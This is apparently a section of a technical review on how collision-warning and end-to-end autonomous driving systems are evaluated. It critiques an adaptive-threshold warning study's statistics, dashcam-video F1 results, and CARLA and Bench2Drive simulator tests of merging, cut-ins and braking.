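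Open-loop scores that are not based on distance can be better predictors of closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for eight complete driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. NAVSIM's overall score, which combines measures such as progress and collisions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress measure alone and only 0.45 for the collision measure. Eight methods are a small sample, and the comparison does not show whether the correlation holds for merging or braking individually.

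### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows only one of the things that could have happened. If a merging driver could have taken the gap in front of the ego vehicle but took the one behind, a forecast of the front gap counts as an error, even if both were equally likely. Distance errors can also favour a forecast that could never come true. Suppose the two gaps are 20 metres apart and drivers choose each one half the time. A model that always predicts the front gap is right half the time and wrong by 20 metres otherwise. A model that always predicts the midpoint, where no driver would choose to go, is wrong by 10 metres every time. Both models have an average error of 10 metres, but the second does better on worst-percent scores.

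The combined model of Thuremella and colleagues sometimes failed when its predictors disagreed. If one predicted that a vehicle would go straight and another predicted that it would turn, the weighted average could run between the two paths. The researchers suggest using this disagreement to warn the planner that the forecast is unreliable.

Recordings also don't show how other drivers would have responded to the system under test. A merging driver may have pulled in because the recording car slowed down, and might have waited if a self-driving car had kept its speed. A low error on that recording would then be poor evidence of how the merge would have gone. A vehicle ahead usually brakes for the traffic in front of it, so the recording is a better guide to what it would do ahead of a different car. Open-loop errors are weaker evidence in merging and dense traffic, where drivers constantly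 react to one another.

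## A collision-warning study with F1 scores in six scenarios

In November 2025, Hu and colleagues published a forward collision warning system and gave its F1 score in six traffic scenarios: motorway merging, urban intersections, sudden braking, cut-ins, congestion and curved roads. It scored highest in all six. They wrote that the comparison methods fluctuated widely between scenarios and presented the contrast as evidence that their own system is robust. Their published figures are detailed enough to check this claim.

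### From past movement to a risk value

The system first uses 0.8 seconds of past movement, in eight steps, to predict where the surrounding vehicles will be over the next 1.2 seconds. One part of its neural network estimates how strongly nearby vehicles influence each other, and another tracks how their movement changes over time. A statistical correction then puts a margin around each forecast, wide enough to contain the true position at a chosen rate. With a target of 90%, the margins contained the true position 91.3% of the time. A forecast takes 12.3 milliseconds, compared with 45.6 for HiVT, one of the predictors Hu and colleagues tested against.

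The system then calculates a risk value R, a weighted sum of three parts:

R = w₁ × prediction risk + w₂ × motion risk + w₃ × road risk

prediction risk = (1 / smallest predicted distance) × e^(−TTC/τ) × (1 + uncertainty of the forecast)

Prediction risk therefore rises as the vehicles get closer, as the predicted time to collision (TTC) falls and as the forecast becomes less certain. The constant τ sets how quickly risk fades as TTC grows. Motion risk rises with the relative speed and relative acceleration of the two vehicles. Road risk rises with the ego vehicle's speed and the curvature of the road. Hu and colleagues do not list the three weights among their settings, so other researchers cannot recalculate R from the paper.

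Warnings came 2.8 seconds ahead on average, more than twice the length of the forecast. Many of them probably depended on the vehicles' current motion, or on extrapolating that motion beyond the forecast.

### A threshold that follows recent risk

Many warning systems sound an alarm when risk exceeds a fixed limit. Hu and colleagues use a limit that moves. At each step, the system takes the last 50 risk values, including the current one, and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It warns if:

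R > μ + λσ

The sensitivity λ worked best at 2.2, although the paper also mentions adjusting it between 1.5 and 3.0 for different driving modes. If the rule takes ten readings a second, as the predictor does, 50 readings cover five seconds.

The idea comes from statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a machine starts to behave unusually. It is attractive in congestion because risk values there fluctuate constantly. This makes σ large and raises the threshold, which prevents an alarm at every small slowdown.

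However, the rule responds only to changes in risk, not to its level. If a driver follows a lorry far too closely at a steady distance for more than five seconds, all 50 readings are the same. The current reading then equals the mean, so the system gives no warning, however high the risk is.

A steady rise has a similar result. Suppose risk climbs in a straight line through the whole window, with readings of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50. The mean is 25.5 and the standard deviation is 14.6, so the latest reading is (50 − 25.5) / 14.6 = 1.68 standard deviations above the mean. This is below 2.2, so there is no warning. A steeper climb doesn't help, because it increases the standard deviation in proportion. The same calculation for other patterns gives:

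| Pattern in the last 50 readings | Latest reading above the mean, in standard deviations | Warning at λ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, however high | 0 | No |
| Straight-line rise throughout | 1.68 | No |
| Rise with the square of time throughout | 2.14 | No |
| Flat, then a jump at the latest reading | 6.93 | Yes |
| Flat, then high for the last 8 readings | 2.27 | Yes |
| Flat, then high for the last 9 readings | 2.11 | No |

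After a sudden jump in risk, the warning would stop within a second even if the danger remained. When risk rises in a straight line after a calm period, the warning starts at the beginning of the rise, when the risk is still low, and stops after 25 readings, while the risk is still climbing.

The rule also has no lower limit. On a quiet road where risk has been perfectly flat, the smallest increase exceeds the threshold. If risk only fluctuated at random around a harmless level, about 1.2% of readings would exceed it, or more than 400 an hour at ten readings a second. (This assumes independent, normally distributed readings. Real risk values change more smoothly, so the crossings would form fewer and longer alarms.)

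Developers could fix much of this by adding two fixed limits, one above which the system always warns and one below which it never does. They could also calculate the mean and standard deviation from a period of safe driving, so that the warning threshold does not rise as the danger grows. The published rule does not include either change.

### The six scores

Hu and colleagues compared their system with three others in each scenario. HiVT+TTC forecasts movement with HiVT and warns based on TTC. Enhanced-TTC is a modified TTC method without a learned predictor. MPC stands for model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the vehicle's motion. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

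| Scenario | New system | HiVT+TTC | Enhanced-TTC | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merging | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Urban intersection | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Sudden braking | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Cut-in | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Congestion | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Curved road | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Range | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
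| Standard deviation | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The new system is clearly more accurate in this test. Its lowest score, 0.88 in congestion, is higher than the best score of any other method. HiVT+TTC has a slightly smaller range and standard deviation, but neither system is clearly steadier, because the ranges differ by only 0.01, which could come from rounding.

Hu and colleagues support their claim about fluctuation mainly with Enhanced-TTC, which scored 0.71 in congestion and 0.73 on curved roads. But Enhanced-TTC scored poorly in nearly every scenario, and its curved-road score is only 0.03 below its mean. They also attribute the fluctuation to the fixed rules of such methods. HiVT+TTC presumably uses a fixed TTC limit too, yet it scored 0.82 in congestion. The new system's lead over HiVT+TTC is smallest in congestion, at 0.06 compared with 0.08 in each of the other five scenarios,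 although a moving threshold should help most in congestion.

The scenario comparison also leaves out two methods that were in the overall test. One of them, a deep-learning risk model called DL-Risk, had a higher overall F1 score than MPC or Enhanced-TTC, so including it would have made the scenario comparison more demanding.

The choice of measure also matters. The new system's F1 of 0.95 in sudden braking means that about 10% of the relevant cases (those that were dangerous or set off a warning) were errors. Its F1 of 0.88 in congestion means about 21% were errors, more than double the rate in sudden braking. The highest error rate for HiVT+TTC is only 1.4 times its lowest, and the ratio for the other two methods is about 1.5. The new system makes the fewest errors in every scenario, but its error rate varies the most in relative terms.

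### Why the scores rise and fall together

All four methods did best in sudden braking, and three of the four did worst in congestion. Across the six scenarios, the new system's scores correlate with those of each of the other methods at between 0.88 and 0.97. Much of the spread in scores therefore seems to come from the test cases rather than from weaknesses particular to one method.

Different base rates alone could cause the gap in F1 between congestion and merging. With the new system's overall recall and false positive rate, F1 would be 0.88 if 37% of the congestion cases were dangerous and 0.93 if 73% of the merging cases were. Hu and colleagues do not give the base rate for any scenario, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap base rates explain.

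They do not give the number of cases either, so it is hard to judge how much chance affected the scores. If each scenario had 60 relevant cases, chance alone could explain the range of F1 scores for both the new system (0.07) and Enhanced-TTC (0.11).

The nearly constant lead over HiVT+TTC suggests that the test had far more than 60 relevant cases per scenario. With 60, the lead would typically vary by about 0.035 from chance alone, even if the two methods' chance errors had a correlation of 0.5, but it varied by only 0.008. Variation that small would normally require about a thousand relevant cases per scenario, though six leads allow only a rough estimate. The differences between scenarios are real if the test was that large, but chance could explain most of them if it was small, although such a regular lead would then be surprising. Publishing the number of relevant cases in each scenario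 would show which explanation is right.

### A test in which half the cases were dangerous

The overall results cover all six methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| HiVT+TTC | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| DL-Risk | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.834 | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Trajectron++ with TTC | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.823 | 14.5% | 11.2% |
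| MPC | 0.831 | 0.794 | 0.812 | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Enhanced-TTC | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 18.7% | 13.4% |

The overall share of dangerous cases in the test can be calculated from the new system's row. For every 100 dangerous cases, the system gave 89.6 correct warnings. Since 7.2% of its warnings were wrong, it also gave 89.6 × 0.072 / 0.928 = 6.95 false alarms. It gave false alarms in 8.2% of the harmless cases, so there were 6.95 / 0.082 ≈ 85 harmless cases for every 100 dangerous ones. About 54% of the test cases were therefore dangerous.

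Real driving is nothing like this. If the recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the new system's results at lower base rates would be:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If 1% of cases were dangerous, nine out of ten warnings would be false. But the false positive rate could be lower in ordinary traffic if the test's harmless cases were unusually difficult.

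A balanced test also makes poor methods look better. With a base rate of 54%, a device that warned in every case would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70. Enhanced-TTC's overall score of 0.768 is only about 0.07 higher.

The same calculation gives a base rate of 49 to 50% for each of the five comparison methods. If all six methods ran on the same cases, every row should have the same base rate, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. Either the new system ran on a different set of cases or at least one of its published rates is wrong. Its lead over the other methods depends on all six having had the same test.

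### Missing details and conflicting figures

The false negative rates don't match the recalls. The new system's recall of 0.896 means it missed 10.4% of the dangers, but the table lists 6.8%. A false negative rate of 6.8% would mean a recall of 0.932 and an F1 of 0.93. The mismatch appears in all six rows and is largest for Enhanced-TTC, where the table lists 13.4% and the recall implies 25.4%. A different definition doesn't obviously explain the mismatch. As a share of all test cases, for example, the new system's missed dangers would be about 5.6%.

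Hu and colleagues also write that the system gives at least 1.8 seconds of warning in 95% of dangerous situations. This is impossible if it gives no warning in 10.4%, or even 6.8%, of them, so the 95% may refer only to the situations where it gave a warning.

Removing the part of the system that handles interactions between vehicles increased the average displacement error (ADE) from 0.73 to 0.92 metres, and removing one that follows change over time increased it to 0.98. In both cases F1 stayed at exactly 0.912. Replacing the interaction part with a simpler network raised the error only to 0.79 metres but lowered F1 to 0.895. F1 could have stayed the same after the two removals because the warnings hardly depend on the forecast, but it is then hard to see why a smaller loss of accuracy would lower it. Hu and colleagues may not have repeated the warning test for every version.

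The distance errors are inconsistent as well. On highD, a set of German motorway recordings, the average displacement error is 0.67 metres in a table and 0.42 metres in the text. On NGSIM, recordings from two US motorways, the final error is 1.61 metres in one table and 1.52 metres in another. Sudden braking is described in the text as the most challenging scenario, although every method had its highest F1 score there. These discrepancies make a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between scenarios hard to trust, though they do not show that the system performs badly.

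The sources of the test cases are also unclear. Hu and colleagues describe three public datasets: NGSIM, which covers US roads, highD, and ETH/UCY, which records pedestrian movements. None of these is an obvious source of test cases for car warnings at urban intersections. They also don't explain where the curved-road cases came from. Argoverse, which does include urban intersections, appears in their table of distance errors but not in their description of the data.

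They also give no rule for deciding which cases were dangerous. Labels based on a measure similar to the system's own risk value would favour the new system, while labels based on TTC would favour the TTC methods. The rule could also affect scenarios differently. In congestion, for example, a distance limit would label far more cases as dangerous than a TTC limit would.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that performance declines in extreme weather and poor light, which they attribute to the sensors, but they give no scores for these conditions. Their forecasts use only positions already extracted from recordings, so the results from the six scenarios cannot show how well the complete system would work when a camera is dazzled or a vehicle is partly hidden.

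### The evidence for the moving threshold

The study's most useful result comes from changing only the warning rule while keeping the same predictor. F1 was 0.768 with a fixed threshold and 0.912 with a moving one, and the share of errors among relevant cases fell from 38% to 16%. The ADE was 0.73 metres in both versions, so the improvement came from the rule and not from better forecasts.

This comparison avoids a problem with the scenario table, where the new system differs from HiVT+TTC in both its predictor and its warning rule. Testing HiVT with the moving threshold would have separated the two effects. Since changing the rule alone shifted F1 by 0.144, the threshold could account for most or all of the new system's 0.067 lead over HiVT+TTC.

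Hu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the fixed threshold, and a poor choice would exaggerate the benefit of replacing it. They also report an F1 of 0.834 for a version without the adaptive algorithm, but do not explain how it differs from the fixed-threshold version. If 0.834 is the fairer comparison, the gain is about half as large.

Hu and colleagues seem to have chosen the moving threshold's settings on the same cases they used for the final test, which would give it another advantage. They tried window sizes from 10 to 100 readings and values of λ from 0.5 to 4.0, and the best F1 in this search was 0.912, the same as the headline result. The choice of settings had a noticeable effect, since increasing the window from 10 to 50 readings raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.912. Testing on a separate set of cases would show how much of the improvement remains.

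The study reports the comparison with a fixed threshold only for the whole test. Repeating it in each of the six scenarios would show whether the moving threshold makes performance steadier. Given how the rule works, the moving threshold should do well when risk jumps suddenly and badly when danger builds slowly, as when the ego vehicle gradually closes in on a slower car.

### F1 scores in ten groups of dashcam videos

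A more recent study gives enough detail to work out most of what is missing from the six-scenario table. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) present BADAS-2.0 in *Beyond the Beep*. The system, from the dashcam company Nexar, estimates the probability of a collision directly from video. They tested it on 888 nine-second clips in ten groups, using the same warning threshold for each group. The groups cover a mix of road users, weather and manoeuvres, but not merging, cut-ins or congestion.

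The paper does not list the number of events in each group, but the percentages it reports for four models fit only one set of counts. There were 435 events in total, so the base rate was about 49%. In this table, an early warning is one that came before the event.

| Group | Events | F1, BADAS-1.0 | F1, BADAS-2.0 | Early warnings, BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 0.842 | 0.938 | 86 (79%) |
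| Pedestrian | 79 | 0.929 | 0.981 | 74 (94%) |
| Intersection | 54 | 0.803 | 0.973 | 52 (96%) |
| Rain | 37 | 0.868 | 0.961 | 35 (95%) |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 0.807 | 1.000 | 29 (91%) |
| Cyclist | 30 | 0.896 | 0.923 | 28 (93%) |
| Passing or overtaking | 30 | 0.853 | 0.938 | 30 (100%) |
| Motorcyclist | 25 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 24 (96%) |
| Snow | 25 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 25 (100%) |
| Fog | 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 14 (100%) |

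The range of F1 scores across groups fell from 0.197 for its predecessor to 0.077 for BADAS-2.0, and the lowest score rose from 0.803 to 0.923. No group got worse, and the range narrowed because the weakest groups improved, which is better evidence of robustness than a small range alone.

However, this evidence covers only these ten groups. Goldshmidt and colleagues collected extra training videos of rare situations such as animal crossings, fog and overtaking, then tested the system on the same categories. The results show that this worked, but not how the system handles rare situations for which they collected no videos.

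The way Goldshmidt and colleagues found clips may also have raised BADAS-2.0's scores. They ran BADAS-1.0 on millions of unlabelled drives and sent clips with high risk scores to human reviewers. This method was less likely to find events that BADAS-1.0 missed, and BADAS-2.0, which has a similar design, may miss some of the same ones. The researchers also searched by location, weather and type of scene, which would have reduced this bias.

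The animal and overtaking scenarios have the same F1 score, 0.938, but the warnings were much more useful for overtaking. The system warned of all 30 overtaking events in advance, and its score there is consistent with four false alarms and no misses. It gave an early warning for only 79% of the animal events. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to animals running into the road and leaving almost no time to react.

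In the infrastructure group, the F1 of 1.000 means that the system detected all 32 events without a false alarm, but only 29 warnings came before the event. The other three were too late to help the driver but apparently still counted as correct. Late detections were possible because the clips continue for three seconds after each event. Hu and colleagues do not explain whether late warnings counted as correct.

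Average lead times can also mislead when a system misses events. The smallest BADAS-2.0 model warned 1.46 seconds ahead on average, compared with 1.31 seconds for the largest, but it gave early warnings for only 85.5% of events instead of 91.3%. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain that the small model missed events that developed late, and these would have lowered its average. This effect cannot explain the long lead times that Hu and colleagues report, because their system had both the highest recall and the longest average lead time of the six methods.

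Most of the ten groups are too small for a detailed ranking. Wilson's method gives BADAS-2.0 a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 1.00 in fog, one of its best scores, and 0.83 to 0.97 for cyclists, its worst. These intervals overlap. Its F1 for cyclists is consistent with 30 detected events and five false alarms, in which case two fewer false alarms would have raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95.

### Other ways to report warnings by scenario

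Even a large collection of real incidents may contain very few of a particular type. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure of collision risk on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, including 1,787 rear-end events but only 29 merging events. If a system warned of 26 of the 29 merging events, its recall would be 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.96. For the rear-end events, the same recall would have an interval of only about 0.89 to 0.91.

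Jiao and colleagues report precision at 80% and 90% recall for each type of event, so readers can calculate F1. At a fixed recall, F1 differs between types only because of false alarms, although precision still depends on the base rate. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026).

Testers can also hold the base rate constant. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) pairs each of 356 simulated scenarios from Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests with a copy without the hazard. A system passes a pair only if it avoids the collision in the first version and gives no false alarm in the second. Half the cases in every scenario type are therefore dangerous, which removes the differences in base rate that make the six scores from Hu and colleagues hard to compare. A system that always warned would have an F1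 of 0.67 on such a set but would fail every pair.

The pairs still don't reflect how often drivers meet each hazard, and a road without the hazard may be an easy case. A harder copy might keep the other vehicle but have it stay in its lane.

Cases can also come from real warnings issued by vehicles already on the road. *A-TTC* describes an adaptive warning system for heavy lorries, developed from 3,519 warnings that researchers checked on video. The system adapts to both the driver and the traffic, using camera images and vehicle data to classify driving as distracted, normal or harsh with 84.8% accuracy. Because every case began with a warning from an existing system, the collection can show which warnings were unnecessary but not which dangers that system missed. Researchers would need continuous recordings or crash reports to measure recall.

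## Simulator tests of complete driving systems by manoeuvre

Closed-loop simulator tests can show what a recording cannot, such as whether a driver on the main road makes room for a merging car. Testers judge the system by whether it completes the manoeuvre without a collision or a traffic violation. Most of the tests below use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### The distance at which a merge becomes possible

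Many merging tests are too easy to be informative. If the next car on the main road is far away, almost any system can merge safely, and if it is very close, most systems will wait. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculated the distances at which a safe merge is only just possible and concentrated their tests around them. They tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

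In their merging test, one car approaches on the main road and another stands still beyond the merging point. The researchers first worked out how quickly each autopilot brakes and accelerates. A safe merge then has to meet two conditions:

distance of the approaching car ≥ its speed × time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merging point + its braking distance

distance of the stationary car ≥ braking distance of the ego vehicle from its speed at the merging point

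Suppose Apollo drives towards the merging point at 10 metres per second and is 17.3 metres away, just far enough to stop. If it accelerates instead, it arrives in about 1.6 seconds. In that time, a car on the main road travelling at the limit of 80 km/h covers 35.6 metres, and it needs another 59.5 metres to stop, so the critical distance for the approaching car is 95.1 metres. The stationary car must be at least 21.8 metres beyond the merging point to meet the second condition.

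Li and colleagues varied the ego vehicle's speed and changed both distances between 0 and 320 metres. They started with steps of 40 metres and added tests wherever the autopilot switched between waiting and merging. They recorded whether the car waited safely, merged safely or crashed for each combination. The following results are for Apollo starting from a standstill at the merging point, with the approaching car 90 metres away.

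| Distance of the stationary car | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 m | Waits safely |
| 5 to 30 m | Merges safely |
| 35 to 85 m | Waits safely |
| 90 to 320 m | Hits the approaching car |

A safe merge was possible throughout this row, because the critical distances were 59.5 metres for the approaching car and zero for the stationary one. In the crashes, Apollo stood still until the other car reached the merging point, then pulled out and hit the side of that car. Apollo crashed only when the road ahead was clearest, which should have made merging easier.

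This row contains all eight of Apollo's collisions in 1,002 merging tests. In the tests from a standstill, Apollo always waited when the approaching car was 85 metres away, and it had no collisions at 95 metres. A tester using only 40-metre steps would have tried 80 and 120 metres and found no collisions.

### Results by manoeuvre for the four autopilots

Li and colleagues ran 14,506 tests across four manoeuvres. They counted collisions, software failures, blocked roads and traffic violations as defects.

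| Manoeuvre | Tests | With any defect | With a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| Crossing at a give-way sign | 3,622 | 50.2% | 6.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 34.8% | 0% |

Merging had the lowest defect rate but the highest collision rate. These figures do not estimate how often the autopilots would crash on the road, because the researchers concentrated on difficult distances.

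Apollo had 2,688 lane-change tests and Autoware had 381, so Apollo's many software failures strongly affect the figures in the lane-change row. If each autopilot counts equally, the defect rates are almost the same, at 15.3% for lane changes and 14.8% for merging.

Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it did not change lanes in any of the 381 tests, even when it could have done so safely. A perfect safety score for a manoeuvre means little unless testers also report how often the system completed it.

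An autopilot that passed one test did not always handle an easier one the same way. When Apollo approached the merge at 15 metres per second, it usually merged if the other car was 65 to 80 metres away, waited if it was 90 to 150 metres away, and merged if it was 160 metres or more away. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system behaves consistently between two distances they have tried.

### The same tests on end-to-end AI autopilots

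In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied this method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. They ran each test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation. In the 2024 study, the researchers had instead removed sources of randomness to make the results repeatable.

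In one merging test, five runs of InterFuser produced four different verdicts, including a safe wait, a safe merge and a collision. Even five runs can miss a serious fault. A system that crashes in one run out of five on average has a 33% chance of completing five runs without a crash.

Both generations of autopilot performed best at merging. All eight systems could wait safely and merge safely in at least some tests, although all four AI autopilots also had merging collisions. Three of these four were too cautious to change lanes even when it was safe, and none of the four could wait safely at a give-way sign.

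In tests that began as the light turned yellow, InterFuser and MILE crossed safely most of the time. When the light was red instead, both drove through it, so their good results at yellow lights may have come from ignoring the lights.

Li and colleagues also ran the four systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark of longer drives. It uses the driving score described earlier, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for each incident. The penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that completes 90% of its route but does each once scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

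InterFuser scored highest on all four sets of routes, from 55.8 to 79.5, and Transfuser came second. These scores hid several problems:

- InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions on the Leaderboard, but all of them did in the critical-distance tests.
- Transfuser came second overall even though it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.
- Hard braking by the vehicle ahead is one of the Leaderboard's ten hazard types, but only one of the four sets of routes included it.
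- Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, and the score penalised the ego vehicle for these too.

The Leaderboard also revealed faults that the critical-distance tests missed. InterFuser, for example, often stopped in the middle of the road at a red light and waited through several cycles, so it ran out of time.

### Bench2Drive's five abilities

Bench2Drive, a more recent CARLA benchmark, scores five driving abilities separately. It has 44 scenario types with five short routes each, 220 in total (*VECTOR-Drive*, 2026). Each ability score is the percentage of routes that the car completes without a serious infraction.

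Its categories are broader than their names suggest. In examples from *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), merging includes pulling out of a parking space, and emergency braking includes stopping for a pedestrian while turning left. A high emergency-braking score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a system responds well when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

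*Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) lists these results, in per cent. Its own system is a version of SimLingo designed to run more efficiently.

| System | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 8.1 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| TCP-traj | 8.9 | 24.3 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 34.2 |
| DriveMoE | 34.7 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 40.0 | 59.4 | 47.9 |
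| Orion | 25.0 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 30.0 | 69.2 | 54.7 |
| SimLingo | 54.0 | 57.0 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Efficient SimLingo | 47.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 65.4 |

VAD has the smallest range, 16 percentage points, because it scores poorly on every manoeuvre. SimLingo's range is 35 points, but its worst score is more than twice VAD's best.

All six systems scored much lower in merging than in emergency braking. The efficient version of SimLingo averaged only 1.6 points less than the other version, but it scored 12 points higher in overtaking, 8 points lower in emergency braking and 6.5 points lower in merging.

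More recent systems have improved on some of these scores. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that CriticVLA scores 61.3% in merging and 76.3% in overtaking, and matches SimLingo's 88.3% in emergency braking. Copied results need checking, because *MAPLE* (2026) gives TCP-traj 28.8% in merging instead of 8.9%, although the reported mean of 34.2% fits only the lower figure. In the same table, the system with the smallest path error has the lowest driving score, which is consistent with the weak link between distance errors and driving quality found elsewhere.

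The number of routes that test each ability varies widely. The published percentages are consistent with about 190 routes for traffic signs, 80 for merging, 60 for emergency braking, 45 for overtaking and only 10 for giving way. These add up to 385, so many of the 220 routes must count towards more than one ability. Because the mean gives each ability equal weight, one more success in giving way raises the mean by 2 percentage points, while one more in traffic signs raises it by about 0.1.

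These counts help interpret a result from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper describes an add-on for existing driving systems that scores possible speeds for risks such as collisions and traffic-light violations. The add-on improved every ability of two older systems but had mixed effects on a stronger one, TFv6. The route counts below are calculated from the percentages.

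| Ability | TFv6 | With speed scoring | Change in successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 89.5% | 96.8% | +14 |
| Giving way | 40.0% | 50.0% | +1 |
| Overtaking | 97.8% | 77.8% | −9 |
| Emergency braking | 91.7% | 75.0% | −10 |

Across these four abilities, the lowest score rose and the range shrank by 11 points, from 58 to 47. These changes are weak evidence of greater robustness, because one extra successful route in giving way accounts for the whole rise in the lowest score and for 10 of those 11 points. Meanwhile, the car failed nine more overtaking routes and ten more emergency-braking routes.

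### Waymo's end-to-end benchmark

Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark uses the dataset of rare scenarios described earlier, which has cut-ins as one of its groups. It scores each planned path by how well it matches paths that human raters have judged. This allows for more than one acceptable response, unlike a score based only on distance from the recorded driver's path.

The benchmark is open-loop, however, because the car never follows its planned path. A good score for cut-ins means the system planned a sensible response to the recorded situation. It doesn't measure whether the system would keep a safe gap afterwards, or recover if it braked too late. The scores are therefore not comparable with Bench2Drive's success rates, but they come from real camera images and real traffic.

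### Separating prediction failures from planning failures

A collision in a simulator does not by itself show which part of the system failed. The system may have missed the other vehicle, forecast its path wrongly, or planned badly despite a correct forecast.

Examining the system's internal data just before a mistake can show whether detection, prediction or planning caused it. In Apollo's merging crashes, for example, the simulator had given the autopilot the other car's true position, so a detection error was not the cause. The next step would be to check Apollo's forecast when it pulled out. If the forecast showed the other car stopping, the prediction was wrong, but if it showed the car reaching the merging point, the error was in the planner.

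Another way is to replace one component and repeat the test. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) did this with PLUTO, which normally receives the true positions of other road users, and VAD, which works from camera images. It tested both designs with both kinds of input and compared their overall driving scores.

| Design | True positions | Camera-based perception |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 |

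Using true positions improved the scores by only 3 to 4 points, while the designs differed by 16 to 17 points. Perception errors therefore explain little of VAD's poor performance.

The researchers then changed the camera-based PLUTO towards VAD's design in steps. Removing its candidate reference lines for the road ahead lowered its score from 61.37 to 60.01. Replacing its prediction module with VAD's and feeding the results to the planner lowered the score further to 58.39, still 14 points above VAD's. Changes to how VAD represented its planned path, learned to plan and filtered out uncertain objects raised VAD's score by 12 points, so planning seems to have been VAD's main weakness.

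These are overall scores, so a prediction module that matters mainly in merging could have a larger effect on the merging scores. A difference of one or two points over 220 routes could also be due to chance.

*DriveMind* (2026) gives results by ability for a similar test. Its system keeps an updated estimate of what other road users intend to do. Adding this component raised the score for giving way from 30% to 70% and for overtaking from 57.8% to 91.1%. The overtaking gain is much stronger evidence because it represents 15 more successful routes out of 45, while the larger gain in giving way probably represents only four more out of ten. With the component, the system's mean across all five abilities was still only 58.2%, so it must have averaged about 43% in the other three.

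In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) calculated how many camera images per second NVIDIA's driving software needed to process to avoid a collision in a cut-in. They did the calculation once with the other car's actual movements and once with the software's own perception and forecasts. Most of the difference between the two results came from the forecasts, not from errors in estimating the other car's current position or speed.

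They also lowered the processing rate in simulations until the car crashed, which shows how much margin each manoeuvre left. In an ordinary cut-in, the car avoided a collision even at one image per second. It needed three images per second in a closer cut-in, and six in a cut-out at 40 miles per hour that revealed a stationary obstacle. Tests at only the normal rate of 30 images per second would not reveal these differences.

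Replacing a forecast with the truth is harder than doing the same for perception, because in a closed-loop test another driver's future path can depend on what the ego vehicle does. In a merge, there may be no single true path to give the planner. The method works better when the other vehicle follows a script, as when a lead car brakes at a fixed moment.

### What simulation leaves uncertain

Simulated drivers may be more or less cooperative than real ones. In the 2024 tests, the same autopilot drove both the ego vehicle and the approaching car. When Apollo approached the merge at 5 or 10 metres per second, it had no collisions, partly because the other Apollo car slowed down to let it in, which a human driver might not have done.

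The other car can also make a system look worse. In some of InterFuser's merging collisions, the ego vehicle had already joined the main road and stopped behind the stationary car when the second InterFuser car ran into the ego vehicle. Testers recorded these collisions as merging failures, although the second car had failed at following another vehicle.

The four AI autopilots had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second (14 to 23 km/h), so their merging results are weak evidence of how they would join a motorway. Li and colleagues note that low speeds can hide faults that would appear at higher speeds.

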